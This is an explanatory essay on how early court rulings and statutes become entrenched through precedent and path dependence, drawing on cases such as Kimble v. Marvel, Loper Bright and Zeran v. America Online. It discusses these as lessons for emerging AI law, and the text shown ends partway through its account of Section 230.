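# Court rulings, statutes and the path dependence of AI governance

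## How court rulings and statutes become hard to change

Legal rules for a new technology come mostly from judges, whose decisions in particular disputes build up into the common law, and from legislatures, which enact statutes. American judges have now issued their first rulings on copyright in AI training, harm from chatbots and software agents that act for their users. The European Union and several US states have passed statutes written for AI.

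Early court rulings and statutes can outlast the facts behind them. A 1997 appeals court ruling on an online message board, for example, shaped the liability of American internet companies for decades. Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that later outcomes depend on the order and content of earlier steps, not only on present conditions. Whether the first AI rulings will bind far more capable systems in the same way depends a good deal on ordinary legal rules and procedures.

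### From a dispute to a precedent

A lawsuit in the US federal courts starts before a single judge in a trial court. The defendant will often file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at the start. The judge decides the motion assuming that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and so can write a long opinion on a new legal question before anyone has produced evidence about how the technology works. That opinion may end the case for the parties, but no other judge has to follow it.

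The losing side in a federal trial court can appeal to one of thirteen federal courts of appeals, most of which cover a group of states called a circuit. A published decision by one of these courts is binding authority, which means trial judges in the circuit must follow it, and later panels of the same court normally must too. Elsewhere it is only persuasive authority, which judges may follow if the reasoning convinces them. Supreme Court decisions on federal law bind every court in the country, but the justices choose their cases and take fewer than 100 a year out of thousands of requests, according to Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* Each state has its own hierarchy of courts, and its top court has the last word on that state's common law. Lawyers call an earlier decision of this kind a precedent. *Stare decisis* is the practice of following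 precedents, even when the later court might have decided otherwise.

Courts usually have no binding precedent on a new technology, so persuasive precedent carries more weight. If a second judge follows the first, a third sees two rulings that agree, and many courts can end up adopting a position that only one judge thought through. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of research on imitation, covers models of this process among courts. It also reports an objection from Talley, whose 1999 model found that true cascades need very restrictive conditions, partly because judges publish their reasons, which lets a later judge see whether the first opinion was poorly reasoned.

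Only the holding of a case, the part needed for its result, is binding. Legal theorists have argued for a century over whether that part lies in the judge's reasoning or in the particular facts. *What About the Precedent* (2021) traces the dispute to Halsbury, who favored the reasoning, and Goodhart, who favored the facts. For example, a court might reject a claim over a chatbot's false statement because the company had displayed a warning. If the facts define the holding, the decision covers chatbots with warnings, but if the reasoning does, it might cover any software that carries a disclaimer. Kozel, in *The Scope of Precedent*, found that Supreme Court justices commonly defer to the sweeping rationales of earlier opinions, so a case with narrow facts can still set a broad precedent.

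A court that dislikes a precedent has two main options, distinguishing it and overruling it. Distinguishing a precedent means declining to apply it because the new facts differ in a way that matters. Police may search objects they find on a person under arrest, and for a while it was reasonable to treat a phone as another container. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to extend that rule to smartphones, citing how much they store. Any court can distinguish a precedent, even a court bound by it. Only the court that set a precedent, or a higher one, can overrule it, which means rejecting it outright. Overruling is rare, and Pew counted 236 instances among the 29,202 rulings the Supreme Court issued through its 2024 term.

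That count leaves out less explicit changes. Feldman explained in an interview on WNIN (2026) that the justices often narrow a precedent without openly overruling it, partly because constant overruling would leave lower courts and the public unsure what law to follow.

### Why a court's reading of a statute can outlast the arguments for it

Passing or amending a federal statute in the United States takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the Council of member governments adopt them. An EU regulation applies directly, while a directive requires each country to write its own law to achieve a common aim. Most member states belong to the civil law tradition, in which judges rely mainly on written rules, but national courts must still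 follow the EU Court of Justice on what EU law means.

Statutes use general words, and disputes reveal what they leave unsettled. An unclear provision remains open to several readings until a high court chooses one. That reading can then be harder to undo than a rule of pure common law, because American judges see maintaining common-law rules as their own job and fixing statutes as the legislature's. They therefore give extra weight to their earlier readings of statutes, a practice called statutory stare decisis.

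The usual modern example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015). Stephen Kimble held a patent on a Spider-Man-style toy that shoots foam string from the palm of the hand. He sued Marvel in 1997, and in the settlement Marvel bought the patent for about half a million dollars plus 3% of future sales, with no end date. Neither side knew at the time of *Brulotte v. Thys Co.*, a 1964 decision about a hop-picking machine, in which the Court had read the patent statute to forbid royalties on sales made after a patent expires. When Marvel later came across the decision, it asked a trial court to declare that it could stop paying in 2010, and won. The appeals court called the *Brulotte* rule "counterintuitive" but upheld the ruling because it was bound by precedent. Judge Richard Posner, in another circuit, had also applied the rule in 2002 even though he thought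 the criticism of *Brulotte* was just.

Six of the nine justices voted to keep the *Brulotte* rule. Writing for the majority, Justice Elena Kagan accepted the broad scholarly view that such royalties often do not harm competition. But she wrote that overruling a precedent requires a "special justification" beyond the belief that it was wrongly decided, and that critics of a ruling on a statute "can take their objections across the street" to Congress. Congress had amended the patent laws repeatedly since 1964, including the section on which *Brulotte* rested, and had rejected bills in 1987 and 1988 that would have replaced the rule with the test Kimble preferred. The majority did not know whether any businesses had relied on the rule when writing contracts, but it counted that possibility in favour of keeping the rule.

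Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the Patent Act contains nothing about royalties after expiry, so the 1964 Court had made policy rather than interpreting the statute. Kagan answered that the extra weight attaches to every decision interpreting a statute, "in whatever way reasoned". This matters for new technology because it protects a rule that a judge added as firmly as a close reading of the text. Her argument from congressional inaction seems weaker than the rest of her opinion. Bills fail for lack of time or votes as well as on their merits, so their failure is weak evidence that Congress liked the rule. But her main argument is that correcting the mistake is Congress's job, and this does not require Congress to have approved of the rule. The practical problem is that the Court and Congress can each fix the mistake, and each can leave it to the other.

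Until 2024, federal agencies could also update how some statutes were read. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered, even if they would have read it differently. The agency could later adopt a new reading, even if a court had already read the same unclear words another way. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide the best reading themselves. They may consider an agency's view, and Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, but an unclear statute no longer does so by itself. An early appellate reading of an unclear statute is therefore now more likely to last, because an agency can no longer replace it with a new interpretation.

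The justices added that earlier holdings upholding specific agency actions under *Chevron* are still subject to statutory stare decisis. Nash (2025) argues that this assurance raises serious questions.

*Loper Bright* also shows that this extra weight has limits. The Court held that *Chevron* conflicted with the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and discarded it, even though Congress could have amended the Act at any point in the 40 years the doctrine stood. In April 2026, the majority in *Louisiana v. Callais* applied what it called an "updated" version of the framework from a 1986 reading of the Voting Rights Act instead of discarding it, according to the National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering*.

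Constitutional precedents get less protection than rulings that interpret statutes, because Congress cannot correct them with an ordinary statute. The Congressional Research Service finds that the Court is less reluctant to overrule them. They can still last a long time. A 1935 ruling that let Congress shield members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal survived until June 2026, when six justices overturned it (Bomboy 2026, in *The Supreme Court in Review*).

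### Three kinds of path dependence

Railway track gauge is a simple example of path dependence. George Stephenson's gauge is still in use, although none of the early nineteenth-century equipment built to it is. Puffert explains in *Path Dependence* that the gauge persists because track and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit what is already there.

The standard account for law is by Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law*, an article of 2001 that separates three strands.

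- Increasing returns, an idea from economics: each decision makes it more likely that the next will take the same form, since following a worked-out answer is cheaper than starting again. Every licence that lawyers drafted around *Brulotte*, and every lower court that applied it, made the rule a little more expensive to abandon.
- Evolutionary path dependence, from biology: the law stays much the same for long periods, changes quickly under some outside shock, and even then works with inherited material. After the Civil War federal courts broke with precedent unusually often, for instance when the Supreme Court struck down the exclusion of Black jurors.
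- Sequencing, from the theory of rational choice: the order in which questions reach a court affects where it ends up. The NAACP, the civil rights organisation, challenged segregation in graduate and law schools before it asked the Court, in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), to abandon the "separate but equal" doctrine for public schools.

Gillette (2000) observes in *The Path Dependence of the Law* that precedent reduces a judge's duty to justify a decision when the judge sees nothing new in the case, which arguably makes judges less likely to notice that conditions have changed. Bell (2013) argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that how far a rule can change depends on how "embedded" it is, meaning how many other parts of the law rest on it. Kagan made much the same point in *Kimble* when she warned that overruling *Brulotte* could threaten a web of related decisions.

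Some large-scale evidence suggests that the hold of precedent has grown. *When Common Law Ages* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) scores 3,976,542 American decisions from 1800 to 2000 by how later judges cited them. It takes the number of later decisions that cite a ruling but none of the cases it relied on, subtracts the number that cite both, and divides by all relevant later decisions. A score near 1 marks a break with the past. *Brown* scores 0.33, compared with 0.03 for *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that had upheld segregation, and about 0.1 for a typical case of 1954. The average score fell steeply through the nineteenth century and then levelled off, though the US Supreme Court had bursts of disruptive decisions late in the twentieth.

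Lee and colleagues suggest two causes, political polarisation among judges and the growing volume of cases. Published cases grew roughly as the population to the power of 1.74, so a doubling of the population went with more than three times as many cases. The trend in their score remains after they correct for citation inflation, but the score only measures how judges cite. If a judge cited a whole line of authority but distinguished an old case so narrowly that it no longer had any effect, the score would count the ruling as continuity. The study is therefore better evidence that open breaks became rarer than that the law stopped changing.

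*The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law* (Sourgens 2016) defends the system because it allows this kind of quiet movement. Judges start from precedent and then ask which facts have changed, so they can accommodate new technology by distinguishing earlier cases. The paper argues that much more openness than that would tend toward arbitrary rule. Hathaway thinks judges often pay too little attention to facts, and proposes that courts relax stare decisis where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. The two disagree largely about whether judges notice in time that a difference matters, which is where Gillette's worry applies.

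### Telling lock-in from harmless persistence

An old rule is not necessarily a bad one. Countries that drive on the right do so for historical reasons, and this harms nobody. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, treat the claim that path dependence is inefficient as one that needs examining. Roe (1996), in *Chaos and Evolution in Law and Economics*, argues that very inefficient arrangements tend to die out, while chance starting conditions help determine which of the tolerable ones survive. Lock-in is the narrower case in which a rule lasts because changing it is more burdensome than keeping it, even if people know of a better one.

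By that test *Brulotte* is a less clear case than its critics suppose. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out in *Kimble* that the parties to a licence can spread the royalties earned during a patent's 20 years over 40 years of payments, or license a trade secret alongside the patent and keep charging for the secret after the patent expires. Nobody had shown the Court evidence that the rule had prevented inventions. Even if the rule is a poor one, it may do little damage because it is easy to avoid.

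The wording of a law also affects how well it suits later conditions. "Drive under 55 miles per hour" is a rule, which depends on a couple of facts that anyone can check. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, which a judge or jury applies by weighing the circumstances. Better brakes can make a higher speed reasonable without any change to the standard, but the speed limit stays at 55 until someone rewrites it. However, standards are more expensive to apply and their results are less certain. Kagan counted the simplicity of the *Brulotte* rule as a further reason to keep it, since a court need only check whether a licence charges for use after the patent expires.

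Judges, too, can write bad rules. In 1927 the Supreme Court held, in effect, that a driver who could not otherwise be sure a railway crossing was safe had to get out of the car and look. In 1934, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, the Court limited that ruling and returned the question of reasonable care to juries.

The two histories suggest asking of any rule, whoever made it, who could change it, what burdens the change involved, and how long it took. The same court changed the crossing rule after seven years, in one more lawsuit. The Supreme Court or Congress could change the rule in *Brulotte*, but neither has been willing to bear the burdens of doing so, and the rule had stood for more than half a century by the time of *Kimble*. These burdens include lawyers' fees, finding enough votes in a legislature, disruption to the contracts and products that people have built around the rule, and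 the losses of those who live under a bad rule while they wait for it to change.

Precedents that the Supreme Court eventually overturned had stood for about 29 years on average, by Pew Research Center's count, and those overturned in the 20 terms to 2024 had stood for about 38 years. These averages are easy to misread because they exclude the rulings that still stand, some of which are surely mistaken.

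## Why a rule drawn from one dispute can fit later disputes badly

In 1870 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that the merit of the common law is that it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards." Admirers of judge-made law still argue that a judge with real people in front of her can see what a rule would do to them, while a legislator has to imagine it. The same idea helps explain why American federal courts decide only actual disputes, not hypothetical questions.

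If Holmes was right, the burdens that keep old rules in place do less harm than they might, because judges at least start from good information. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, an article of 2006, argued that the information is often misleading. Solow-Niederman has since put his question to AI lawsuits, in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*

### One vivid case, one general rule

Schauer starts from the fact that a court's reasons can apply well beyond the dispute at hand. A court that explains its decision therefore makes a rule for a whole class of disputes, whether or not it means to. To make that rule well, the court needs some idea of what other disputes the class contains. Any rule-maker has to guess at this, but a judge guesses while deciding one particular dispute, which can skew the guess.

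Psychological research suggests that a judge will see the dispute before her as more typical than it is. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call availability. Someone who buys insurance a week after a hurricane will usually think another hurricane is more likely than someone who buys after a quiet year, although the storm has not changed the odds. A first figure or example also pulls later estimates toward it. This effect, called anchoring, has been found even in people told to ignore the first number. Framing affects attention, so when the judge imagines other cases, she looks for whatever stood out in the first.

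The judge also has to decide the case, and people notice less when a task is demanding. Pilots busy with the controls can miss another aircraft in plain view. In principle, a court could reach the wrong result for the parties to announce a better rule for everyone else, or say almost nothing about the rule. Schauer thinks courts more often choose the rule that leads most directly to the right result for the parties.

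Schauer's main example is *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). The city commissioner in charge of the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued the newspaper over an advertisement by civil rights leaders. The errors in it were mostly trivial and it is doubtful that they hurt his reputation, but an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court ruled that a public official who sues for libel must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Libel suits by officials more often concern something like a newspaper's charge of financial wrongdoing. No other country adopted the rule in the following forty years. Schauer claims that the same justices would almost certainly have written a different rule if someone had simply asked them to write one for libel suits by public officials, though he does not claim that the rule is bad.

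In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), a less famous example, the US Supreme Court had to decide what expert testimony juries may hear. The expert in the case blamed the design of a tyre that was bald and had been badly repaired several times. The justices wrote a standard well suited to keeping out bogus experts, but they had no serious data on how common such experts were.

Schauer concedes that his examples may be as unrepresentative as the cases he criticizes, and offers them only to show that the problem exists. The experimental findings also may not apply to courts. He argues that the experiments already account for any real information a vivid example carries, so the effect that remains is a net distortion. But a judge, unlike a person buying insurance, hears two opposing lawyers, one of whom has every reason to say that the case is unusual.

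An experiment by Holyoak and Simon comes closer to what judges do. Rachlinski uses it to support Schauer in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*. Participants decided whether a man was liable for posting a damaging statement on an internet bulletin board, which depended partly on whether such a board is like a newspaper. Some participants read good things about his character and others read bad things. This affected who won, and it also changed participants' views on whether the internet resembles a newspaper, a question unrelated to anyone's character. The participants were not sitting judges, but the result shows how sympathy for one party could determine how the law classifies a new technology.

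### Which disputes reach a judge

A vivid case does little harm as the basis for a rule if it is typical, but Schauer and Zeckhauser (2011) explain in *The Trouble with Cases* why it often is not. Most accidents and quarrels never become lawsuits, most lawsuits settle, many losers accept the verdict, and appeals courts publish opinions in only some of the appeals they hear. Ordinary disputes are more likely to drop out at each stage.

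The usual economic account of settlement supports the same conclusion. Litigation is expensive, so two sides who agree on who would win can save money by settling at roughly the value of that result. Those who keep litigating tend to disagree about who would win, and people disagree most where the law is unclear.

This has two opposite effects on precedent. A rule may work well 99 times in 100 while the courts hear mainly about the hundredth, which tempts them to tinker with a good rule. But a plainly mistaken precedent can escape review. If it clearly favours one side, the other side has little reason to pay for a lawsuit it expects to lose, so the courts never get the case that would let them correct the rule. Schauer concludes that correction will lag behind error. This form of lock-in can occur even if no judge respects the precedent, as long as lawyers predict that judges will.

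Some parties also choose which cases to pursue with the resulting rule in mind. Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) separates repeat players, such as insurers, from "one-shotters", such as a person hurt in a car crash. An insurer cares about both the money at stake in one claim and the rule that will govern its next thousand. It can settle with the claimants who would probably win and take the weaker claims to judgment. The injured person usually wants the money and has no reason to refuse a good offer for the sake of future claimants.

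Suppose a company faces ten similar claims. In two, the claimant has a 70% chance of winning, and in the other eight the chance is 10%. If all ten went to judgment, claimants would win 22% of them on average. If the company settles the two strong claims, claimants win an average of 10% of the rest, and every precedent comes from a weak case. Later claimants with strong cases have to explain why those precedents do not apply to them.

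Galanter reasoned from incentives and did not measure how often this happens. The skew can also favour claimants, and whichever side chooses the cases, everyday disputes are the least likely to produce a precedent. Schauer and Zeckhauser imagine a cigarette maker that settles two dozen cases, accepts a dozen verdicts, and appeals the one in which the smoker had ignored especially obvious warnings. A lawyer for smokers would settle or drop most cases and appeal for the most sympathetic client. In a class action, where one person sues on behalf of many, the judge must find that this person's claim is typical, but the lawyers will put forward only someone likeable. Campaigning organisations can be repeat players too, as the NAACP was when it chose the order of its school cases.

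Publicity also filters which disputes influence people's behavior, even when they end in jury verdicts, which create no precedent. Restaurants heard about the large award against McDonald's for a hot coffee burn, but few heard about the similar claims that failed or settled for small sums, or about the billions of cups that hurt nobody. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that restaurants across the country served cooler coffee afterwards, though they did not check.

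### What reading other cases can repair

Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts Schauer's central point but replies that he leaves out much of what judges traditionally do. A judge who feels bound by precedent has to read the old cases. Before she discards a rule because it gives a bad result today, she will normally find at least one dispute in which it gave a good one. If no rule applies, she looks for analogies, which again leads her to consider the facts of other disputes.

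Courts that reason by analogy also tend to change the law in small steps. Sherwin's example is a cave that opens on one person's land and runs beneath another's. Earlier cases had given underground minerals to whoever owns the surface above them. A court can extend that rule to caves without working out a general theory of who makes the best use of land, and any mistake would be limited to caves.

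Sherwin has no data, and she admits that both habits carry old mistakes forward. She also thinks they survive only because judges follow them without much reflection, so too much criticism could gradually end them. New technology adds a further difficulty, because the first judge to face it finds only cases about other things and has to choose which older thing it resembles. In the bulletin board experiment, a stranger's good or bad character swayed that choice.

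Rachlinski puts more weight on the number of courts. Appeals judges work from a written record, at a greater distance from the witnesses. Courts in other states face the same question with different parties, and lawyers can compare the answers. The question may even reach them from opposite sides. For example, one court may hear a consumer who wants her money back because a credit card's low opening rate misled her, while another hears the card company suing a consumer who will not pay. A legislature would normally see the practice only from the misled consumer's side. Rachlinski thinks the Supreme Court is the most exposed to the problem, since it has no court above it and no equal to compare answers with.

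Schauer's own remedy is for courts to delay setting a rule until they have seen a range of disputes, deciding the early ones on narrow grounds and giving few reasons. He cautions that later judges may still see the following cases through the first one, which applies to any first ruling on a technology. Waiting therefore reduces the distortion without removing it.

### Statutes written after one event

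Legislatures do not have to start from a single case, but they often do. Schauer and Zeckhauser collect American statutes named after victims. Megan's Law, which makes released sex offenders register with the authorities, is named after a seven-year-old whose murder led New Jersey to act. The Brady Law on gun sales is named after President Reagan's press secretary, who was shot and permanently injured by a man aiming at Reagan, although gun control mostly concerns professional criminals and domestic violence. A legislature that acts after such an event can hardly pass a law that would have failed the person it names. The event therefore influences the statute as strongly as the parties influence a judge, even if later cases look quite different. Lobbyists and committee chairs choose witnesses with this influence in mind.

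The two authors still see a difference of degree. Litigation by definition involves a real dispute, so there is almost always a danger that the example will distort the rule. In legislation that danger arises only sometimes, though increasingly often. They do not conclude that either way of making rules is better overall.

Rachlinski's example is the federal law on abandoned hazardous waste, usually called Superfund, which Congress passed after the contamination of Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company had buried thousands of barrels of waste there, homes were later built on the land, and by the late 1970s the waste was leaking into basements and gardens. The statute made a site's past and present owners, and anyone who had deposited waste there, pay for the cleanup, however careful they had been. That suited Love Canal, where many families faced one solvent company. At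 many other sites some of the companies had gone bankrupt, so the remaining ones had to pay for the cleanup. Cleanup standards fit for a residential street also applied to empty rural land. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency ranked hazardous waste sites sixteenth among the country's environmental problems, while the public ranked chemical waste first.

Rachlinski compares drawing a rule from one dispute to overfitting in statistics, where a model fits its data so closely that it predicts new data badly. The availability heuristic explains why Congress acted. Congress may well have been right to act, but it tailored the law too closely to that dispute. A court would have had less room to make this mistake, because it can do little more than award money or order one party to stop, and the next case would have brought different facts.

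He concludes, contrary to normal practice, that courts should deal with vivid disasters, which they are good at sorting into types, and that legislatures should take the slow problems that need research and trade-offs, such as tobacco or fatty food. Political pressure works against this division because a disaster is often what gets a bill passed. The division also helps little with a new technology, which tends to produce its first shocking incident before anyone has studied it for long.

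### How far a precedent reaches

An early precedent could mislead even judges with none of these biases, because later disputes are different. Callander and Clark (2017) built a mathematical model of this problem in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*.

In one model, the facts of every possible case lie along a line, with similar cases close together. Each point on the line has a legal outcome, a number that measures, for example, how acceptable a police search is. A judge who knew the number would allow the search if it were above zero and not if it were below. As the facts change, the outcomes follow a random path called Brownian motion. The path's drift is the predictable part, the rate at which outcomes tend to change as the facts change. Its variance sets how far the path strays from that trend.

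In one model of courts, a high court can discover the true outcome of a case by hearing it, but it has time for only a few. Lower courts must decide the rest from the outcomes the high court has found. All the courts want the same results and have no political agenda. When a new case lies beyond the last precedent, the best guess is that precedent's outcome plus the drift (the expected change in outcome per unit of distance) multiplied by the distance from the precedent. The variance of the true outcome around that guess grows in proportion to the distance.

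In a hypothetical example, a precedent has an outcome of 2, the drift is −0.5, and the variance is 1 per unit of distance.

- At distance 1, the expected outcome is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1. The true outcome falls below zero, so that following the precedent gives the wrong result, about 7% of the time.
- At distance 3, the expected outcome is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.73. The chance of a wrong result is now about 39%.
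- At distance 4, the expected outcome is zero and the precedent is no better than a coin toss.

A lower court that knows the drift will stop following the precedent at that point. A court that doesn't know it and still applies the precedent at distance 6 will be wrong about two times in three. Callander and Clark assume that judges know the drift but accept that real lower courts may not. It is hard to see how anyone could know the drift for a new technology, since it describes how the right legal answer changes as the technology does.

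A second precedent reduces uncertainty about the cases between it and the first. Suppose the high court hears the case at distance 6 and finds an outcome of −1. For a case between the two precedents, the best guess lies on the straight line joining them, and the variance is the product of the case's distances from each precedent, divided by the distance between the precedents. At distance 3 the expected outcome is still 0.5, but the variance falls from 3 to 1.5 and the chance of error from 39% to about 34%. Judges who work this way look only at the nearest precedent on each side, which is close to what lawyers mean by reasoning from analogy. Uncertainty is bounded between precedents but grows without limit beyond the last one, where a technology that keeps moving in one direction keeps producing cases.

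The model also yields path dependence. The best case for the high court to hear next depends on what it found in earlier cases, and the sequence follows no regular pattern. When the court chooses among cases that lie between two conflicting precedents, its best choice is almost always somewhere between the closest call and the most unusual case, because the ruling matters mostly for what lower courts learn from it about similar cases.

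In the model, legal doctrine can become more complicated but never simpler. If one precedent allowed a search at point 0 with an outcome of 2, and another allowed a search at point 6 with an outcome of 1, lower courts will allow every search between those points. If the high court then hears a case at point 3 and finds an outcome of −1, lower courts must allow searches up to point 2, forbid them from there to 4.5, and allow them again after that. Later rulings can move the edges of this exception but cannot remove it.

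That last result depends partly on the model's assumptions. The high court in the model is never mistaken about a case it has heard, so it has nothing to overrule, and it cannot replace a patchwork with one broad principle. Real courts sometimes simplify the law. Rachlinski points out that American judges sorted the many ways products injure people into manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn.

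Placing disputes on a single line is another simplification, and precedent settles fewer new cases without it. Schauer and Zeckhauser simulated disputes that turn on several factors, each of which always counts against the defendant. A new case is settled if it is at least as bad on every factor as one that a defendant lost, or no worse on any factor than one that a defendant won. The table gives the percentage of new cases that meet neither condition and so remain open to argument.

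| Number of factors | After 10 decided cases | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 57.5 | 20.6 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 48.8 | 29.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |

When disputes involve ten factors, even 500 decided cases settle almost nothing. Real disputes often involve more than ten, so a judge who wants to distinguish an early ruling can nearly always find a difference. The facts alone therefore do not compel later judges to follow early rulings. If those rulings still bind tightly, this must be mostly because of how broadly courts state their reasons and how willing later judges are to defer to them.

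### Whether the law settles on a better rule

Judges can openly overrule a precedent. *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) models this with judges who prefer different rules and for whom replacing a precedent takes effort. A judge therefore keeps a rule she considers somewhat wrong, and overrules one only when it is far enough from her preferred rule to justify the effort. She replaces it with the rule she prefers, which a later judge with other views may overrule in turn. The law in the model is unstable and rarely reaches the efficient rule, even when the parties choose which disputes to litigate.

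*The Evolution of Common Law* (2007), by the same two economists, reaches a more hopeful result for judges who distinguish precedents instead of replacing them. Each judge still has an agenda, but she pursues it by making one more fact relevant. Over many cases the biases tend to cancel out and the law takes more of the important facts into account, so it improves on average. This agrees with Sherwin's preference for small steps, but it depends on having many cases.

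Niblett, Posner and Shleifer looked for such improvement in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (2010), which follows 461 appellate decisions by American state courts from 1970 to 2005 in construction disputes involving the economic loss rule. Under that rule, someone who has lost only money, with no injury or damage to other property, generally has to rely on a contract and cannot sue for carelessness. If judge-made law tends towards one best answer, 35 years of commercial litigation over a single rule should have shown it. They found that the law did not settle at any stable point and that it developed differently from state to state. Plaintiffs' choice of claims, the parties' relative economic power (as Galanter would have expected) and federal decisions that state courts had no duty to follow all influenced its course.

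The study counts against the assumption that time and repeated litigation alone will correct a poor initial rule. But it covers one rule in one industry, which cannot represent the whole common law. It also found a lack of convergence, which is not the same as lock-in; if anything, the states avoided getting stuck with whichever answer came first.

In *Empirically Testing Dworkin's Chain Novel Theory* (2005), Lindquist and Cross examined how far precedent constrains judges. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin had compared judges to novelists writing successive chapters of one book, each less free than the last. In federal appeals decisions, Lindquist and Cross found some evidence that precedent restrains judges' political leanings, but the restraint did not keep growing stronger as cases accumulated. A long line of decisions gives a judge more precedents to follow but also more to choose from.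 On that evidence, a rule may be hardest to escape while its precedents are few and consistent.

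## Online platforms: how one 1997 ruling fixed the meaning of Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress passed it in 1996, a federal appeals court first interpreted it a year later, and for more than twenty years nearly every other court agreed with that interpretation. If precedents are hardest to escape when they are few and consistent, the law on online platforms should be an example. The dispute was mostly about the word "publisher", which Congress did not define.

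### Two trial rulings and a statute

Defamation law treats publishers and distributors of other people's words differently. A newspaper that prints a libellous letter is a publisher, and is liable almost as if its own staff had written it. A bookseller is a distributor, and is liable only if it knew or should have known what it was selling. An online service could resemble either a publisher or a distributor.

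In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal trial judge in New York treated CompuServe like a bookseller. CompuServe carried a daily newsletter of media gossip. An outside firm wrote and uploaded it, and CompuServe did not review it. The makers of a rival newsletter sued over statements in it. The judge compared CompuServe to a library or a newsstand and ruled for the company because nobody had shown that it knew about the statements.

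In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a brokerage sued the online service Prodigy after an anonymous user of its financial bulletin board accused the firm of fraud in a share offering. The firm's founder and its president later pleaded guilty to fraud. Prodigy marketed itself to families and had content guidelines, software that screened posts for offensive words, and board leaders who could delete posts. Stuart Ain, a New York state trial judge, ruled that this control made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper.

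Together, the rulings favoured a service that never looked at its users' posts over one that tried to remove the worst of them. Both came from trial courts, so no other judge had to follow either. Still, on August 4, 1995, ten weeks after Ain's ruling, the House of Representatives adopted an amendment by Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden meant to reverse it. The amendment became Section 230 the following February.

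Under Section 230's central clause, an online service may not "be treated as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another" party. A second clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The statute also preempts inconsistent state law but does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

The central clause plainly reversed *Stratton Oakmont*, but its effect on the distributor's duty in *Cubby* was less clear. That duty begins when someone tells the service about a post. The table shows when a service is liable for a user's defamatory post under each reading of the clause.

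| | Nobody complained, and the service does not moderate | Nobody complained, and the service moderates other posts | Someone complained, and the service left the post up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two trial rulings | Not liable | Liable | Can be liable |
| Section 230, if distributors keep their duty | Not liable | Not liable | Can be liable |
| Section 230 as the appeals court read it in 1997 | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

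### The message board case

On April 25, 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone advertised "Naughty Oklahoma T-Shirts" with slogans about the attack on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board. Whoever posted the ad told buyers to ask for "Ken" and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran in Seattle, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran could not change the number because he ran his business on it. He called AOL the same day and an employee promised to remove the post, but more appeared over the following days. By April 30 he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. After a radio announcer in Oklahoma City read the message on air, he was inundated with death threats.

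Nobody identified the prankster. Zeran sued AOL in April 1996, arguing that it had taken too long to remove the posts, refused to publish a retraction and failed to screen for new ones. A trial judge ruled for AOL on the pleadings, before either side had produced evidence. Zeran appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four nearby states.

In *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* (1997), Chief Judge Harvie Wilkinson wrote for a unanimous three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit that Section 230 "creates a federal immunity" to any claim that would make a service liable for what a user wrote. He said it barred lawsuits over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding what to publish, remove or change.

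Zeran's lawyers argued for a narrower reading, in which Section 230 stopped courts from treating AOL as a publisher but left it liable as a distributor that knew about the posts once Zeran had called. Wilkinson answered that distributor liability is "merely a subset" of publisher liability. Defamation requires publication, so anyone liable for it, including a bookseller who keeps selling a libel he knows about, is a publisher of some kind. Wilkinson also reasoned that if a complaint could make a service liable, the service would have to investigate every complaint. Deleting the post would avoid that liability, so services would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about.

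The court predicted that services would remove lawful material if they became liable once notified of a complaint, but it had no evidence on how many complaints AOL received or what it would cost to check them. The prediction was still sensible. Congress adopted a notice-and-removal system for copyright in 1998, and services do take down lawful material under it after mistaken complaints.

Wilkinson also decided more than he needed to. AOL had hosted some posts and been slow to delete them, so he could have ruled only that a complaint does not remove a service's protection. His phrase "traditional editorial functions" covers much more, and courts later applied it to software that chooses posts for each user, which AOL's bulletin board did not have.

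### Why other courts followed

According to *Court finds America Online protected from suit over content* (1997), a report by the press freedom group RCFP, *Zeran* was the first attempt by a federal appeals court to interpret Section 230. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in June 1998. Such a refusal is not a judgment on whether a ruling is right, and *Zeran* remained binding in only five states.

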